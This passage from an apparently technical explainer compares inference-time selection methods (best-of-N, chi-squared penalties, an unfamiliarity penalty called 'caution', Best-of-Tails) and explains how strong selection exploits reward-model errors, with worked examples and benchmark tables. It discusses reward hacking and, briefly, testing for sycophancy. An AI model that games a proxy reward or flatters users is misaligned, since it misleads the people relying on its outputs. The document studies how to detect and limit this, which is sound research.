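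Weighting responses in proportion to their scores makes selection very mild. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it gives exactly the best-of-2 distribution, however many responses the developer draws. The result also depends on the scale's zero point, which comparison data can't determine. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the better response gets three times the weight of the other, but adding 100 to both scores makes the weights almost equal.

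The exact solution for a chi-squared penalty has neither limitation, because it subtracts a cut-off from every score and gives no weight to responses below the cut-off. If the objective is average reward minus 0.01 times the divergence, and scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution draws only from the top fifth of responses and makes the highest-scoring one ten times as likely as before. Some of the caution that Hsu and colleagues attribute to the penalty may therefore come from their simplified formula.

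Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether pessimism is needed. They judge methods by *win rate*, the chance that a response beats one from a reference policy. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible guarantee if the reward model usually ranks pairs of ordinary responses correctly. They also prove that Huang and colleagues' rule can have an arbitrarily worse win rate than their own new rule. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly gave better results or needed fewer samples.

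But best-of-N can still do badly under the same assumptions if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's new rule penalises a policy for making responses more than M times as likely as under the base policy. With a strict limit at M, the policy with the best proxy ranking samples evenly from the top 1/M of responses. In the example above, with M = 1.8, it samples from the top 56%, of which 90% are correct, and drawing more responses wouldn't lower that share. But with M = 20, it would sample only from the top 5%, all of which are wrong, so developers still have to choose M carefully.

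### Penalising unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The prediction tends to be worse on unusual responses, so they subtract the prediction error from each response's score and choose the response with the highest adjusted score. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the original score.

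They tested this method, which they call *caution*, on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the reward model OASST. They trained the predictor only on responses to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, but also tested the method on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

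| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The combination beat the reward model alone on every test, with the largest difference at N = 512. But on the two unfamiliar sets of problems, ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response worked even better. The penalty seems to have helped there because familiar responses were more often correct, while using the reward model made the selection worse.

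Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model gave a long, wrong answer that ignored the requested format the highest score out of 1,000 responses. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correctly formatted answer from 976th place to first. A predictor trained on ordinary answers may learn what a usable answer looks like without detecting errors in the reward more generally.

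Penalising unfamiliarity could also reject an original answer that is better than the usual ones. Yu and colleagues argue that their penalty is less likely to do this than Huang and colleagues' rule, because it lowers the scores of particular responses instead of limiting the whole distribution. The GSM8K results partly support this, since accuracy with the penalty was higher than the reward model alone achieved at any N. But tests with one correct final answer are weak evidence about tasks where originality matters, such as fiction.

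Yu and colleagues also tried having the predictor imitate a random network instead of the reward model's features. Accuracy at N = 512 was then at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of their method. Predictors that imitated the reward model's features more accurately did slightly worse, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well.

### Adjusting the rule to each prompt

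Hsu and colleagues argue that the right degree of pessimism varies between prompts. Their method, *Best-of-Tails*, estimates how many responses have rewards near the maximum. If there are few, it uses weights that grow exponentially with the reward, to find the rare good responses, and if there are many, it moves towards weights that grow only linearly. They call having many responses near the maximum a *heavy tail*, although the term usually means that extreme values are unusually common.

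If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they model the chance that a response is within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ). A response is within 0.1 of the maximum 1% of the time when κ is 0.5, 10% when it is 1, and 46% when it is 3. The method estimates κ from roughly the top √N scores. It then weights each response by

(1 + (α − 1) × r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

Here κ₀ is a reference value, usually the median of κ across prompts, and a smaller λ means stronger selection. As α approaches 1 the weights become exponential, and at α = 2 they are linear. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 1 gets 148 times as much weight as one scoring 0.5 if the weights are exponential, and 1.8 times as much if they are linear. At α = 1.5 the ratio is 2.9, so a typical prompt gets a rule much closer to the linear one.

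Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models and four reward models, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. With the linear rule, accuracy didn't decline but levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule without the later fall. The pattern was the same on open-ended instructions, where a separate reward model provided the true reward.

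These results are encouraging, but the theory behind the method is weaker. Hsu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far each rule could fall short of the best policy and choose the rule with the lower bound. A rule with a higher bound could still perform better in practice.

Best-of-Tails also uses only the proxy rewards, which aren't enough to determine whether a high-scoring response is good. In the two earlier examples with jointly normal rewards and errors, the proxy rewards had the same distribution, but best-of-16 raised quality in one and lowered it in the other. Best-of-Tails would treat both the same way. It may still help on average if crowded scores tend to accompany errors in real reward models, but only experiments can establish that. Hsu and colleagues add that estimates of κ can be unreliable when N is below 50 or when the scores form several clusters.

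### Why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly. This accuracy determines what best-of-2 does to the share of correct answers, but for larger N it can be badly misleading. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, and compare two reward models:

- The first ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, except that the top 1% of all answers are wrong. It ranks 98% of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer properly.
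- The second gives correct answers one extra point on average and adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. It ranks 76% of such pairs properly.

At N = 256, the first reward model picks a correct answer only 8% of the time, and the second about 95%. The first almost always makes its rare mistake because at least one of the 256 draws usually falls in the top 1%. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but best-of-N depends more on the highest scores as N grows. This is why Sriraman and Block's guarantee, which starts from accuracy on ordinary pairs, requires a well-chosen N.

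Very low accuracy at ranking pairs is still a useful warning that a reward model may fail. In the programming tests by Gui, Shao and colleagues, the reward models that failed ranked pairs at close to chance accuracy or worse. High accuracy is much weaker evidence that a reward model will work under strong selection.

### What to measure before and after optimising

Before optimising, developers should measure the mean reward gap for each prompt on the base policy's own responses, because another model's responses may relate to the reward differently. For best-of-N, the chance that a response with the property outscores one without it is a better first check than the mean gap. Developers can use the same responses to estimate m₁ and m₀ for a penalty, but at a large beta, one or two high-scoring responses may dominate those averages and make the estimate unreliable.

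Developers also need to check the property among the highest-scoring responses, at the top of the quantile curve. With 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, the top 1% contains about 256 responses. If those are roughly independent, the standard error of the property's share is at most about 3 percentage points. This sample gives useful evidence for N up to about 100. For much larger N, most winners come from a smaller group at the very top, and the sample contains too few responses from that group.

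After optimising, developers should measure the property again on new prompts, using people or a detector that played no part in the reward. They should also measure length, expressed confidence and other properties that might have changed instead. A test for sycophancy should include users who are right, because a model that learned to contradict everyone would do well if every user in the test were wrong.
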